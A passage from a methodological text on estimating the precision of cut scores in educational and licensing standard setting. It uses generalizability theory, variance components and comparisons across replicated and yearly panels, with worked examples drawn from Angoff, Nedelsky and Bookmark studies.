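The most direct way to test whether discussion corrects errors or produces conformity is to compare several panels. If it corrects errors, the panels' cut scores should move closer together from one round to the next. If it produces conformity, judgments within each panel will become more alike, but the differences between the panels' cut scores will remain.

### Which round's spread to report

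Suppose five panelists begin with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the standard error of their mean is 2.24. Discussion then moves each panelist halfway toward the panel's mean. This halves the spread, and so halves the textbook standard error to 1.12. But the mean has not moved, so its true standard error is still 2.24, and in this example only the first-round spread gives that value. In the formula, *V* has fallen from 25 to 10 and *r* has risen from 0 to 0.375.

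For this reason, an organiser with a single panel should base the standard error on the first round, provided that the panelists rated alone. The means of every round are also worth reporting, as is the last round's spread, which shows how much disagreement remained. The choice of round matters in the Korean study, where the final cut score is 6.7 points above the existing rule of 192. That difference is more than seven standard errors using the last round's figure, but only one and a half using the first round's, which is weak evidence that another panel would also have ended above 192.

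The first-round figure is still an approximation. It is too small if training had already given the panelists a shared error, or if a dominant member biased the whole panel during the discussion. It may be too large if feedback corrects real mistakes, or if every panel would see the same pass rates and settle near the same cut score. In that last case, the cut score would be reproducible largely because the organisers supplied the information that determined it.

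## Generalizability theory: separating the sources of error

The textbook standard error uses only each panelist's cut score, not the item ratings behind it. In an Angoff study, those ratings form a table with a row for each panelist and a column for each item. An analyst can use this table to estimate the variance components for panelists, items and the residual, and then work out how precise the cut score would have been with more panelists or fewer items.

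Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. The older classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, an online teaching module by Lee, Kim and colleagues, describes the newer theory as a way of dividing that term into distinct parts. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) takes from Cronbach's book the idea that the score someone acts on is only one of many that might have served the same purpose. This idea fits cut scores well. The current edition of the field's handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), presents generalizability theory as one of three main frameworks for measurement error, alongside classical test theory and item response theory.

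### From ratings to variance components

The model splits panelist *p*'s rating of item *i* into four parts:

$$X_{pi} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_i + \nu_{pi}$$

Here μ is the grand mean over all panelists and items. The panelist effect, ν<sub>p</sub>, is how far a panelist's average rating lies above or below the grand mean, and the item effect, ν<sub>i</sub>, is the same difference for an item's average rating. The residual, ν<sub>pi</sub>, is what remains of a rating after subtracting the other three terms.

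The invented table of three panelists and four items that gave a standard error of 0.23 items is small enough to show every step. These are its ratings as percentages:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Panelist B | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| Panelist C | 95 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 75 |
| Mean | 88.3 | 70 | 60 | 41.7 | 65 |

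Panelist C averages 10 points above the grand mean, and item 1 averages 23.3 points above it. Together these effects predict a rating of 98.3. C gave item 1 a 95, so the residual is −3.3. A residual may reflect something real, such as a surgeon's familiarity with a surgical item, or a moment's inattention. Nobody can tell these apart when each panelist rates each item only once.

The variance of the three panelists' means slightly overstates how much panelists differ in severity, because each mean also contains some residual variation. Analysis of variance corrects for this. For each source of variation, the analyst calculates a mean square by adding up the squared deviations and dividing by the degrees of freedom, which for panelists is one less than their number. The panelists' deviations are 0, −10 and +10, and their squares add up to 200. Each deviation applies to four ratings, so the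 sum of squares is 800 and the mean square is 800/2, or 400.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Average value over many studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists | 800.0 | 2 | 400.0 | V<sub>pi</sub> + 4V<sub>p</sub> |
| Items | 3,416.7 | 3 | 1,138.9 | V<sub>pi</sub> + 3V<sub>i</sub> |
| Residual | 33.3 | 6 | 5.6 | V<sub>pi</sub> |

The last column shows how to get from mean squares to components. The panelist mean square contains the residual component once and the panelist component four times, once for each item. Subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by four therefore leaves the panelist component. In general, with *n*<sub>p</sub> panelists and *n*<sub>i</sub> items,

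$$V_{pi} = MS_{pi}, \qquad V_p = \frac{MS_p - MS_{pi}}{n_i}, \qquad V_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_{pi}}{n_p}$$

In the example, V<sub>p</sub> is 98.6, V<sub>i</sub> is 377.8 and V<sub>pi</sub> is 5.6. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) gives the longer equations for a writing test in which several raters mark every person's answers to several essay prompts. The analyst uses them to estimate the error in each person's score. In standard setting there are no test takers, and the analyst wants the error in a single number, the average of the whole table.

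### Projecting the standard error

Averaging over panelists divides the panelist component by their number, and averaging over all the ratings divides the residual by the number of ratings. The error variance of the cut score is therefore

$$SE^2 = \frac{V_p}{n_p} + \frac{V_{pi}}{n_p n_i}$$

if every repetition of the study would use the same items. If each repetition would draw new ones, the variation between items contributes as well:

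$$SE^2 = \frac{V_p}{n_p} + \frac{V_{pi}}{n_p n_i} + \frac{V_i}{n_i}$$

Analysts call the items fixed in the first case and random in the second. For the small table, the first formula gives a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, or 0.23 items out of four, the same as the textbook formula. The two formulas agree because the variance of the panelists' cut scores estimates V<sub>p</sub> + V<sub>pi</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>, and dividing it by *n*<sub>p</sub> gives the first formula. Anyone who reports *s*/√*n* is therefore treating the items as fixed.

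Brennan distinguishes two steps, which may use the same data. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, puts them into the formulas with the numbers of panelists and items an organiser is considering.

Suppose a G study with five panelists and 50 items has mean squares of 1,400 for panelists, 1,275 for items and 150 for the residual, on a scale from 0 to 100. The variance components are then V<sub>p</sub> = 25, V<sub>i</sub> = 225 and V<sub>pi</sub> = 150. Panelists differ in severity with a standard deviation of 5 points, and items differ in rated difficulty with a standard deviation of 15. With five panelists and fixed items, the error variance is 25/5 + 150/250, or 5.6, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Treating the items as random adds 225/50, or 4.5, to the error variance.

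| What would change in a repetition | 5 panelists | 15 panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists only | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Panelists and items | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Items only | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The residual component is large, but it adds little to the standard error because the study averages it over 250 or more ratings. If items are treated as random, even an unlimited number of panelists would leave a standard error of 2.1, because adding panelists does not reduce the error from the choice of items. The bottom row would be appropriate for an examination board that keeps the same panel from year to year and writes new items.

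A D study can also show where extra effort would help. With fixed items, doubling the panel to ten reduces the standard error from 2.4 to 1.7, while doubling the test to 100 items reduces it only to 2.3. With random items, the two changes help almost equally, and each gives a standard error of 2.7. An organiser therefore has to decide whether the items are fixed before choosing between a larger panel and a longer test.

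Some designs lower the standard error without requiring more ratings. Five panelists who rate all 50 items make 250 ratings, and so do ten panelists in two teams that each rate a different 25 items, but the second design reduces the standard error with fixed items from 2.4 to 1.8. The two-team design is called nested because each item belongs to only one team. In a crossed design, every panelist rates every item. Nesting makes the components harder to estimate, because if one team's ratings average lower, an analyst can't tell whether the team is severe or received the harder items. Brennan therefore recommends a crossed G study with many panelists and items, since its components can be recombined to project a nested design, whereas a nested study can't supply all the components needed to project a crossed one.

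### Whether the choice of items is an error

Treating items as fixed lowers the standard error even though the data stay the same. A similar choice raises the generalizability coefficient, which resembles a reliability and runs from 0 to 1. In Brennan's writing test, with three prompts and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74 when the prompts are treated as random and 0.88 when they are treated as fixed. But an investigator who treats them as fixed can no longer draw conclusions about how people would do on other prompts.

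The choice is up to whoever uses the result, because it defines the universe of generalization. Brennan makes the same point about raters, noting that one investigator may accept only college teachers of English and another only high school teachers, and neither is wrong. However, if both panelists and items are fixed, every repetition is identical and the error is zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

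In standard setting, one could argue that items are random, since next year's test will contain different ones. One could also argue for leaving the item component out altogether, because a harder test ought to have a lower cut score. If next year's items are harder and the panel lowers its cut score by the right amount, the performance standard has not changed, and it would be odd to call the change in the cut score an error.

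Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, take a position between these. They argue that variation between items adds error to the cut score only to the extent that a panel's average ratings depart from the items' actual difficulty. They estimated how much of the variation counts as error, once on the percentage scale of the ratings and once on the ability scale of an item response model. The two analyses gave somewhat different results, but both led them to conclude that the item component should not simply be ignored.

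The argument is easier to see on the ability scale. The Rasch model is the three-parameter formula with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0. Under it, a borderline test taker of ability θ = 0 has a 73 per cent chance on an easy item with difficulty *b* = −1 and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one with *b* = 1. If a panel rates the items 73 and 27, its ratings are 46 points apart but imply the same ability, so it doesn't matter which item the organiser chose. If the panel instead rates them 65 and 40, it underestimates performance on the easy item and overestimates it on the hard one. The rating of 65 implies an ability of −0.38 and the rating of 40 an ability of 0.59. A test made only of items like the easy one would then have a more lenient standard than a test made only of items like the hard one, although the same panel judged both.

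How much this matters depends on how well panels judge difficulty. In the Nottingham data, average ratings correlated at about 0.83 with the modelled probabilities. Squaring that gives 0.69, which suggests that roughly 31 per cent of the variation between items was unrelated to actual difficulty. If the same were true of the constructed example, about 70 of the 225 units of item variance would count as error. The standard error would then be 2.6 with five panelists and 1.8 with 15, between the figures for fixed and random items. This is only a rough guide, because some of that 31 per cent comes from the individual errors of eight panelists, which the residual component already covers. But the correlation is also unaffected when ratings bunch toward the middle, like the 65 and 40 above, and bunching makes the choice of items matter more.

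Equating removes part of the item component. It is a statistical adjustment that finds the score on a new test form that represents the same ability as a given score on the old one. If actual difficulty varies as much as the ratings do in the constructed example, the difference in average difficulty between two randomly chosen 50-item forms will have a standard deviation of 3 points. A programme that kept a cut score of 65 per cent from one form to the next would make the standard easier or harder to meet by that whole difference. Equating corrects for this, but it carries over the panel's original standard, including any misjudgment of the original items, so that part of the item component remains.

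Park, Yim and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, calculated Angoff cut scores from four subsets of the items in a long examination, the 2017 Korean medical licensing examination. The cut scores were 62.5, 63.1, 64.3 and 64.2 per cent, against 63.5 for the whole examination. The subsets differed by up to 1.8 percentage points, which seems small, and the difference would be error only if the subsets with the higher cut scores were not correspondingly easier.

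### Nedelsky and Angoff ratings

Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, were among the first to apply generalizability theory to cut scores. They used it to estimate how much cut scores from the Nedelsky and Angoff methods would vary, illustrated the approach with data from an experimental test, and considered how disagreement among raters affects the dependability of test results. In both methods, panelists arrive at a probability for each item and add up the probabilities, but Brennan and Lockwood concluded that the differences between the methods may matter more than this similarity.

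Their main concern was the restricted scale of the Nedelsky probabilities. A Nedelsky panelist strikes out some options and assumes a blind guess among the rest, so the probability for a four-option item can only be 25, 33, 50 or 100 per cent. An Angoff panelist who thinks the chance is 75 per cent can write 75, but a Nedelsky panelist with the same opinion has to choose between 50 and 100.

That gap can cause both random error and a shared bias. If panelists who think 75 choose 50 or 100 more or less at random, each such rating gains an error with a variance of 625, more than four times the whole residual in the constructed example. Because the cut score averages 250 ratings, the standard error with five panelists and fixed items would rise only from 2.4 to 2.8, even if every rating had this error. But panelists may share a habit of leaving a second option in play when they are unsure. Their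 cut scores would then all be too low, and no variance component would include this bias. Chang's finding that Nedelsky cut scores were lower than Angoff ones fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Brennan and Lockwood thought the restricted scale might be a reason to seriously question whether the Nedelsky method is suitable in some contexts.

### Panelists who belong to specialties

Panels often contain recognisable subgroups, which the model can include. Park (2022), in *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, reanalysed the ratings of the 360 items in the 2017 Korean examination. Six of the 15 panelists came from medicine, four from surgery, three from primary care and two from preventive medicine. Panelists are nested within specialties because each belongs to only one, and every panelist rated every item.

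| Source | Degrees of freedom | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 359 | 22.3 | 10.4% |
| Specialties | 3 | 29.9 | 13.9% |
| Panelists within specialties | 11 | 49.9 | 23.1% |
| Items by specialties | 1,077 | 3.6 | 1.7% |
| Items by panelists within specialties | 3,949 | 109.8 | 51.0% |

The article labels the second and third rows differently, but the degrees of freedom show which is which. Four specialties have three degrees of freedom, and 15 panelists in four groups have 11. Park concluded that specialty was the main source of error, but if the rows are identified this way, panelists within the same specialty differed from one another more than the specialties did.

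The conclusion may still be right for the cut score, because averaging over 15 panelists reduces individual differences much more than averaging over four specialties reduces the differences between specialties. Panelists contribute 49.9/15, or 3.3, to the error variance. Because the specialties are unequal in size, the analyst multiplies the specialty variance component by the sum of their squared shares of the panel, here 0.289, and gets 8.6. With the tiny residual terms included, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points if another panel might draw on other specialties. If every future panel had the same mix, specialty would be fixed and the standard error would be 1.8. The textbook formula, which ignores the grouping, gives 2.2.

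The article's own figure of 1.43 appears to be a mistake. It comes from dividing a standard deviation of 5.54 by the square root of 15. But 5.54 is the standard deviation of the 360 item averages: dividing the item mean square of 460.5 by 15 and taking the square root gives 5.54. The 15 panelists' cut scores had a standard deviation of about 8.5.

The components can also be used to project the standard error for a panel that Korea did not convene. If all 15 panelists came from one specialty, the full 29.9 would remain in the error variance, and the standard error over specialties would be 5.8. An analyst who saw only that panel would typically calculate about 1.8. These projections rest on only four specialties, and the differences between the specialties fall slightly short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

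The item component, V<sub>i</sub>, is small, but a panel that had followed actual difficulty closely would probably have spread its ratings further. More than 30 per cent of the items on this examination have had success rates of at least 90 per cent, but the panel's highest average rating for any item was 82. This may be partly because borderline candidates do worse than candidates in general. Even so, a small V<sub>i</sub> can mean that the panel hardly distinguished easy items from hard ones, in which case the choice of items could matter more than V<sub>i</sub> suggests.

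Park mainly wanted to compare percentage ratings with yes/no ratings, which he simulated by turning every rating at or above a threshold into a yes. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the generalizability coefficient fell from 0.73 to 0.15. That coefficient measures how well the panel separates items, so it has the same weakness as the intraclass correlation when used to judge a cut score. Park's mean squares imply that the cut score also became less precise, with its textbook standard error rising from 2.2 to 4.6 points. Panelists asked to vote yes or no might give different ratings from the ones Park simulated.

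### Bookmark panels and rounds

A Bookmark panelist supplies one position in a booklet instead of a rating for each item, so the table has no item columns. Li and Wu (2022), in *Application of the Bookmark method*, used groups and rounds as the sources of variation instead. They randomly assigned 12 mathematics teachers to four groups of three. Over three rounds, the teachers set a basic and a proficient cut score on a 40-item test for Chinese ninth-grade students. Panelists were nested within groups, and everyone took part in every round. With *n*<sub>g</sub> groups of *n*<sub>p</sub> panelists and *n*<sub>r</sub> rounds, the error variance is

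$$SE^2 = \frac{V_g}{n_g} + \frac{V_{p:g}}{n_p n_g} + \frac{V_r}{n_r} + \frac{V_{gr}}{n_g n_r} + \frac{V_{pr:g}}{n_p n_g n_r}$$

where the colon means "within".

| Source | Basic cut score | Proficient cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 6.95% | 0% |
| Panelists within groups | 32.81% | 26.74% |
| Rounds | 0% | 0% |
| Groups by rounds | 1.18% | 0% |
| Panelists within groups, by rounds | 59.06% | 73.26% |

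The largest share, in the bottom row, comes from panelists changing their cut scores in different directions from round to round. One teacher's basic cut score fell from 60.6 to 52.4 after the first round and stayed there, while two others never changed.

Li and Wu treated rounds as random, so more rounds reduce the standard error in their projections. This is hard to defend, because random rounds would have to be interchangeable, like items drawn from a pool, but a third round follows two discussions and a first round follows none. The teacher who came down by eight points may have been correcting a mistake. The study also didn't average over rounds to set its basic cut score. The reported score of 52.25 is the mean of the third round alone, while the mean over all three was 52.46. Using Li and Wu's variance shares, the standard error of a single round is about 25 per cent larger than that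 of a three-round average. It seems better to treat the whole sequence of rounds as one repetition of the procedure.

Another approach is the many-facet Rasch model, which places panelists, rounds and cut scores on a single scale. Engelhard (2008), in *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, applied it to 21 panelists who had judged a third-grade mathematics test in Michigan over three rounds. The standard errors of the two lower cut scores changed little between rounds. The error variance of the highest one almost tripled, from 0.0225 to 0.0625, even though later rounds usually bring panelists closer together. This model estimates the severity of the particular panelists who attended, whereas generalizability theory treats them as a sample from a population. Its standard errors are therefore less suited to estimating how another panel's cut scores would have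 differed.

### What the components cannot reveal

Small panels estimate variance components poorly, as they do the standard deviation. In the constructed example, five panelists gave an estimate of 25 for V<sub>p</sub>. If panelists' cut scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 230, so the standard error, estimated at 2.4, could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8. If 15 panelists had produced the same estimate, the interval for V<sub>p</sub> would run from about 12 to 67, and the standard error would lie between 1.0 and 2.2. The estimate of the item component is more precise, with an interval from roughly 150 to 370, because it is based on 50 items. A D study for 15 panelists that uses variance components from a five-panelist G study has all the uncertainty of those five-panelist estimates.

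*Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting* (Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) introduced an online tool that applies the theory to Angoff panels, which makes the calculation easy. An analyst can also estimate how uncertain the variance components are by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the observed data and repeating the analysis on each. In simulations reported in the dissertation *Estimating standard errors of estimated variance components in generalizability theory*, established rules for bootstrapping mostly worked well for normally distributed data and for ratings on several levels, but some results differed for data with only two values, such as yes/no votes. Bootstrapping a panel of five only reuses those panelists' ratings, however, so it can't add the opinions of anyone else.

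Estimated components can also be negative, because the method subtracts one mean square from another. Analysts conventionally replace negative values with zero, as Li and Wu did, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that the source has no effect. Li and Wu concluded that rounds had no effect on the basic cut score, but they had data from only three rounds, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

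More data cannot help estimate the error from a source that never varied. If one facilitator trained all the panelists with one description of the borderline test taker, any effect of that facilitator or description is part of every rating, so it is included in the grand mean but not in any mean square. The same is true of the ordered booklet in a Bookmark study, so Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues had to vary the booklet's difficulty to see its influence.

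To estimate a variance component for facilitators, an organiser needs at least two facilitators, preferably each working with several panels so that their influence can be distinguished from that of the panelists they train. A component for occasions requires panels that meet on different occasions, and the panel effect requires more than one panel. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, consider stability over panels or occasions an important part of the case for a cut score.

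## Replicated and split panels

The panel effect, the shift that all members of a panel share, can be detected only when another panel sets a cut score for the same test and performance level. The difference between the two cut scores then includes this effect, along with the effects of anything else that changed between the studies. An analyst who uses this difference doesn't have to assume that panelists within a panel judged independently, only that no information passed between the panels.

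MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging*, describe some courses for the Year 12 award in New South Wales in which the panelists conferred until they had all chosen the same cut scores. The standard deviation and the textbook standard error were then both zero, although another panel might well have chosen different cut scores. MacCann and Stanley concluded that the only valid way to account for collaboration is to have independent teams repeat every stage, but they thought this too expensive to do regularly.

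### Splitting one panel or recruiting two

An organiser can recruit two panels separately or recruit one group and split it. Splitting is cheaper, but the halves have more in common. The same person chose both, perhaps from the same professional network, and they often train together with one description of the borderline test taker. These shared factors can't make the halves' cut scores differ. Separately recruited panels can also differ in their recruitment, training, facilitator and date, so they will usually disagree more.

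The timing of the split also affects what comparing the halves can show. If everyone trains together and then rates alone, the halves differ only in their members, and their disagreement adds little to what the textbook formula shows. If the halves also hold separate discussions, their disagreement includes the effects of those discussions, such as a persuasive member's influence on one half.

Organisers often balance the halves by profession, sex or region. This makes the comparison fairer but removes a source of disagreement. In the Korean medical examination, for example, specialties differed in severity. That difference would not appear between two halves with the same mix of specialties, though it might be large between two panels made up of whoever was available.

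### The standard error from two panels

With two panels, the calculation is very short. If their cut scores are *A* and *B*, the estimated variance of a single panel's cut score is (*A* − *B*)²/2. Averaging two panels halves the variance again, and taking the square root gives

$$SE_{\text{average}} = \frac{|A-B|}{2}$$

If two panels recommend cut scores of 62 and 68, the average is 65, with a standard error of 3. The standard error for a single panel is √2 times as large, or about 4.2.

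A standard error estimated from only two panels is very imprecise. If the true standard error of a single panel is 4 points, two panels will land within 1.4 points of each other about one time in five, and the formula will then give less than a quarter of the correct value. If panels' cut scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard error runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Close agreement between two panels is therefore poor evidence that the standard error is small, although a large disagreement is fairly good evidence that it is large.

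The testing company ACT used this formula for the 1992 National Assessment of Educational Progress. According to the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), ACT assigned panelists to two groups that followed the same procedure with different halves of the item pool. The groups set three cut scores in mathematics and three in reading for each of three grades, which made 18 comparisons. The standard errors of the averages ranged from 0.25 to 8.76 points, on a scale where students' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 40 in mathematics and 49 in reading.

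The estimated standard errors of the 18 cut scores range from 0.25, for the twelfth-grade Proficient level in mathematics, to 8.76, for the fourth-grade Advanced level in reading. Chance alone would produce a range about this wide if all 18 cut scores had the same true standard error of about 4.5, so the range doesn't show that the panels set some cut scores more precisely than others. The 4.5 is the square root of the average of the 18 squared standard errors. This pooled figure is more trustworthy than any one of the 18, but it rests on less information than 18 independent estimates would provide, because the same panelists set all three cut scores in a grade.

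The National Academies also used the individual standard errors to build confidence intervals. For the Basic level in fourth-grade mathematics, the cut score was 211 and the standard error 1.87. Adding and subtracting two standard errors gave a range of 207 to 215, which they described as a 95 per cent interval and judged "quite good". However, a multiplier of two is appropriate only when the standard error is well estimated. With two observations, the 95 per cent multiplier is 12.7, and the interval runs from about 187 to 235. The range of 207 to 215 is a 70 per cent interval. The National Academies do warn that two replications are too few for a stable estimate.

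Paired panels are most useful to organisations that run many studies, because they can pool the results. If ten tests each have their own two panels, and the true standard error is similar for all ten, the ten differences between panels together give an interval for the standard error of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. ETS (2011) described using two panels of educators to determine how reliable a recommended passing score is. Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, asked whether item judgments and passing scores can be replicated across different panels of experts.

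### Six exercises with three panels each

The most direct study of the panel effect is by Clauser and colleagues (2014). They noted that organisers usually convene only one panel because experts are expensive, and that this implicitly assumes other panels would give similar results. They found little evidence for that assumption, so they collected data from six independent Angoff exercises, with three panels in each, and used generalizability theory to estimate how much of the error variance came from panels.

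The panel effect was negligible in some exercises but made up a large portion of the overall error variance in four of the six. Clauser and colleagues call it an often hidden source of error, and they treat panel and occasion together. This is sensible because, if each panel meets only once, an analyst can't tell whether a high cut score was due to the panelists or the occasion.

They concluded that the variability seen in a single panel is best viewed as a lower bound on the variability to expect from a replication. The reason is clear from the error variance for *k* panels with *n*<sub>p</sub> panelists each, who all rate the same fixed *n*<sub>i</sub> items:

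$$SE^2 = \frac{V_{panel}}{k} + \frac{V_p}{k\,n_p} + \frac{V_{pi}}{k\,n_p n_i}$$

An analyst with one panel can estimate the last two terms but has to leave out the first. Because a variance cannot be negative, leaving it out makes the total too small unless panels do not differ.

In the constructed example with five panelists and 50 fixed items, the last two terms added up to 5.6, giving a standard error of 2.4 points. Suppose panels also differ from one another with a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points.

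| Design | Panelists in total | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of five | 5 | 9 + 5.6 = 14.6 | 3.8 |
| One panel of fifteen | 15 | 9 + 1.9 = 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Two panels of five | 10 | 14.6/2 = 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Three panels of five | 15 | 14.6/3 = 4.9 | 2.2 |

An analyst who saw only the panel of fifteen would report a standard error of 1.4 instead of 3.3. Adding panelists to a single panel could never bring the standard error below 3.0, so two panels of five would be more precise than one panel of any size. This advantage depends on the panels being truly separate, because three tables in one room with a single facilitator would share whatever errors the facilitator introduced.

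A panel's standard error is a lower bound only on average, and an individual panel's standard error can still be too large by chance. The bound also assumes that the analyst uses ratings from the same round as the final cut score. A first-round standard error may exceed the variation among final cut scores if discussion and data bring all panels closer together.

The exercises with a small panel effect also need cautious interpretation, because three panels give only a slightly better estimate of variance than two. If the true panel variance were 9, as in the constructed example, the estimated panel component from three panels of five would be zero or negative about a third of the time, or in about two of six exercises. The results from Clauser and colleagues are therefore also compatible with a similar panel effect in all six exercises, and do not show that some examinations have a panel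 effect and others lack one.

### Replicate panels for college and job training

Measured Progress and WestEd's *National Assessment of Educational Progress Judgmental Standard Setting (JSS)* (2012) reports a larger set of paired panels. The panels were meant to find the scores on the National Assessment's twelfth-grade tests at which a student is academically prepared for college courses or for training in one of five occupations. For each subject and activity, the organisers divided about 20 panelists into two panels with similar mixes of role, sex, region and ethnicity. The panels for automotive technicians were smaller.

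The halves of these split panels were more independent than those of many others. Each half had its own pool of items and its own facilitator for the procedure, but the two shared a facilitator for the subject matter. Panelists placed bookmarks in three rounds, and the median was the panel's cut score. The table gives the mathematics results.

| Activity | Final cut score, Panel A | Final cut score, Panel B | Gap in round 1 | Gap in round 3 |
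|---|---|---|---|---|
| College courses | 201 | 188.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Automotive technician | 167 | 170.5 | 34 | 3.5 |
| Practical nurse | 177 | 192.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Pharmacy technician | 174 | 176 | 40 | 2 |
| Computer support | 164.5 | 184.5 | 17 | 20 |
| Heating and air conditioning | 177 | 172 | 3 | 5 |

The final cut score of Panel A for practical nurses had a standard error of 0.46, calculated from the spread among its ten members with a method designed for medians. The replicate panel's final cut score was 15.5 points higher. The two college panels had standard errors of 1.4 and 2.5, and their final cut scores were 12.5 points apart.

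Pooling the six pairs gives a better comparison. In the last round, the standard error of a single panel is about 8.4 points when estimated from the gaps between panels, but only 4.9 when estimated from the spread within panels. The 95 per cent interval for the first estimate runs from about 5.4 to 18, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In reading, where the final gaps ranged from 3.5 to 22 points, the standard error of a single panel is about 11.

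Measured Progress and WestEd caution that, in theory, standard errors based on the spread within a panel are valid only for the first round. Their mathematics data fit this advice, but partly by coincidence. The first-round spread gives a pooled standard error of 9.0, close to the 8.4 implied by the gaps between the panels' final cut scores. However, the panels' first-round medians differed by much more than that spread would predict, with a standard error of about 16, and later rounds happened to bring the cut scores closer together by about the right amount.

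Replicate panels should converge between rounds if discussion and feedback correct errors, and here the pooled gap shrank by about half. But nearly all of the reduction came from the automotive and pharmacy panels. The other four pairs ended slightly or considerably further apart than they started, although agreement within each panel mostly increased.

In the pharmacy pair, Panel A had a median of 174 in every round. Panel B's median fell from 214 to 206 and then to 176. Eight of its nine members lowered their cut scores in the last round, just after seeing for the first time what percentage of students would reach their cut score. This timing suggests that the panels converged because of the pass rate rather than a better understanding of what pharmacy training requires. However, the feedback came with further discussion, and one pair of panels is not enough to separate the effects of feedback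 and discussion.

### A new panel every year

Organisers without replicate panels may still have a series of yearly ones. MacCann and Stanley used such a series to check the textbook formula. About 80,000 students in New South Wales took each of the School Certificate tests in English and mathematics every year. A panel, typically of six to nine teachers, set five cut scores per test, which divided the students into six bands. The teachers first made their ratings alone, then discussed the results using statistics on students' answers, and finally looked at the work of students near the provisional cut scores.

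Some years' tests were harder than others, so MacCann and Stanley converted the cut scores to the 1998 scale by equipercentile equating, which matches scores that have the same percentage of students below them. They argued that the student population and curriculum were stable, so any remaining variation across the five years should come from the panels. The table compares the standard deviation of the equated cut scores with the textbook standard error from the first stage, averaged over the years.

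| Band | English, textbook | English, over years | Mathematics, textbook | Mathematics, over years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (highest) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

MacCann and Stanley considered the agreement reasonable for practical purposes but recommended the textbook formula only as an approximate guide. They had expected the formula to overestimate the standard error, because it ignored the later stages, and were surprised that it underestimated it for five of the ten cut scores. When the five bands are pooled, the standard error in English is 2.6 when estimated over years and 2.2 from the formula. In mathematics, the corresponding values are 3.4 and 2.4.

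Differences in individual bands probably mean little, since each figure over years is based on only five panels. Nine of the ten textbook figures lie within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the figure beside them, and the tenth lies just outside. The direction of the yearly changes is more informative. In mathematics, all five cut scores were highest in 1998, when New South Wales began reporting results in performance bands. This could be a panel effect, with the 1998 panel severe at every level. But equating would produce the same pattern if students improved after 1998, because it treats any improvement as greater leniency by the panel.

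Yearly panels can also be too similar. MacCann and Stanley point out that the percentages in each band became public, so panelists knew the previous year's results and might have adjusted their severity to match. The teachers also worked from published examples of student work at each level. Both would make the cut scores more stable from year to year than if the panels had not shared this information.

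### Why the same panels agree on one task and not another

Chance explains some of the differences among these studies, and shared information explains more. Experiments that gave two panels more than one task have shown that the task also matters. In *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021), the researchers randomly allocated 15 medical school teachers to groups of seven and eight, after balancing for discipline and experience with the Angoff method. Both groups rated two 100-item tests with the Angoff method and with an alternative in which panelists rate the importance of the knowledge in each item. The table shows the cut scores before any discussion.

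| Method and test | Group of seven | Group of eight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff, test 1 | 44.6% | 38.4% | 6.2 |
| Angoff, test 2 | 40.2% | 39.2% | 1.0 |
| Importance, test 1 | 58.8% | 46.1% | 12.7 |
| Importance, test 2 | 61.8% | 47.0% | 14.8 |

A researcher who had used only the Angoff method on the second test would have reported excellent agreement, with a standard error of 0.5 for the average. But the same people differed by almost 15 points when they rated that test for importance. Perhaps teachers agree on what weak students can do but not on what students ought to know. The group of seven set the higher cut score all four times, so its members may have been more demanding.

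Each group discussed only one of the tests with each method, so the two groups' cut scores for the same test cannot be compared after discussion. With the importance method, the group of seven raised its already high cut score on the first test from 58.8 to 65.6, while the group of eight lowered its cut score on the second from 47.0 to 45.2. Although the tests differ, these changes suggest that discussion does not always bring panels' cut scores closer together.

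In *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*, Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010) split a panel because rating only half of the 300 items on the Canadian dental licensing examination could shorten the meeting from two days to one. Thirty-five dentists and dental educators trained together and were then divided at random, within professional groups, into panels of 18 and 17. Using a yes/no version of the Angoff method, the larger panel judged all 300 items and the smaller one judged a random 150. Both panels then applied the Bookmark method to the whole examination.

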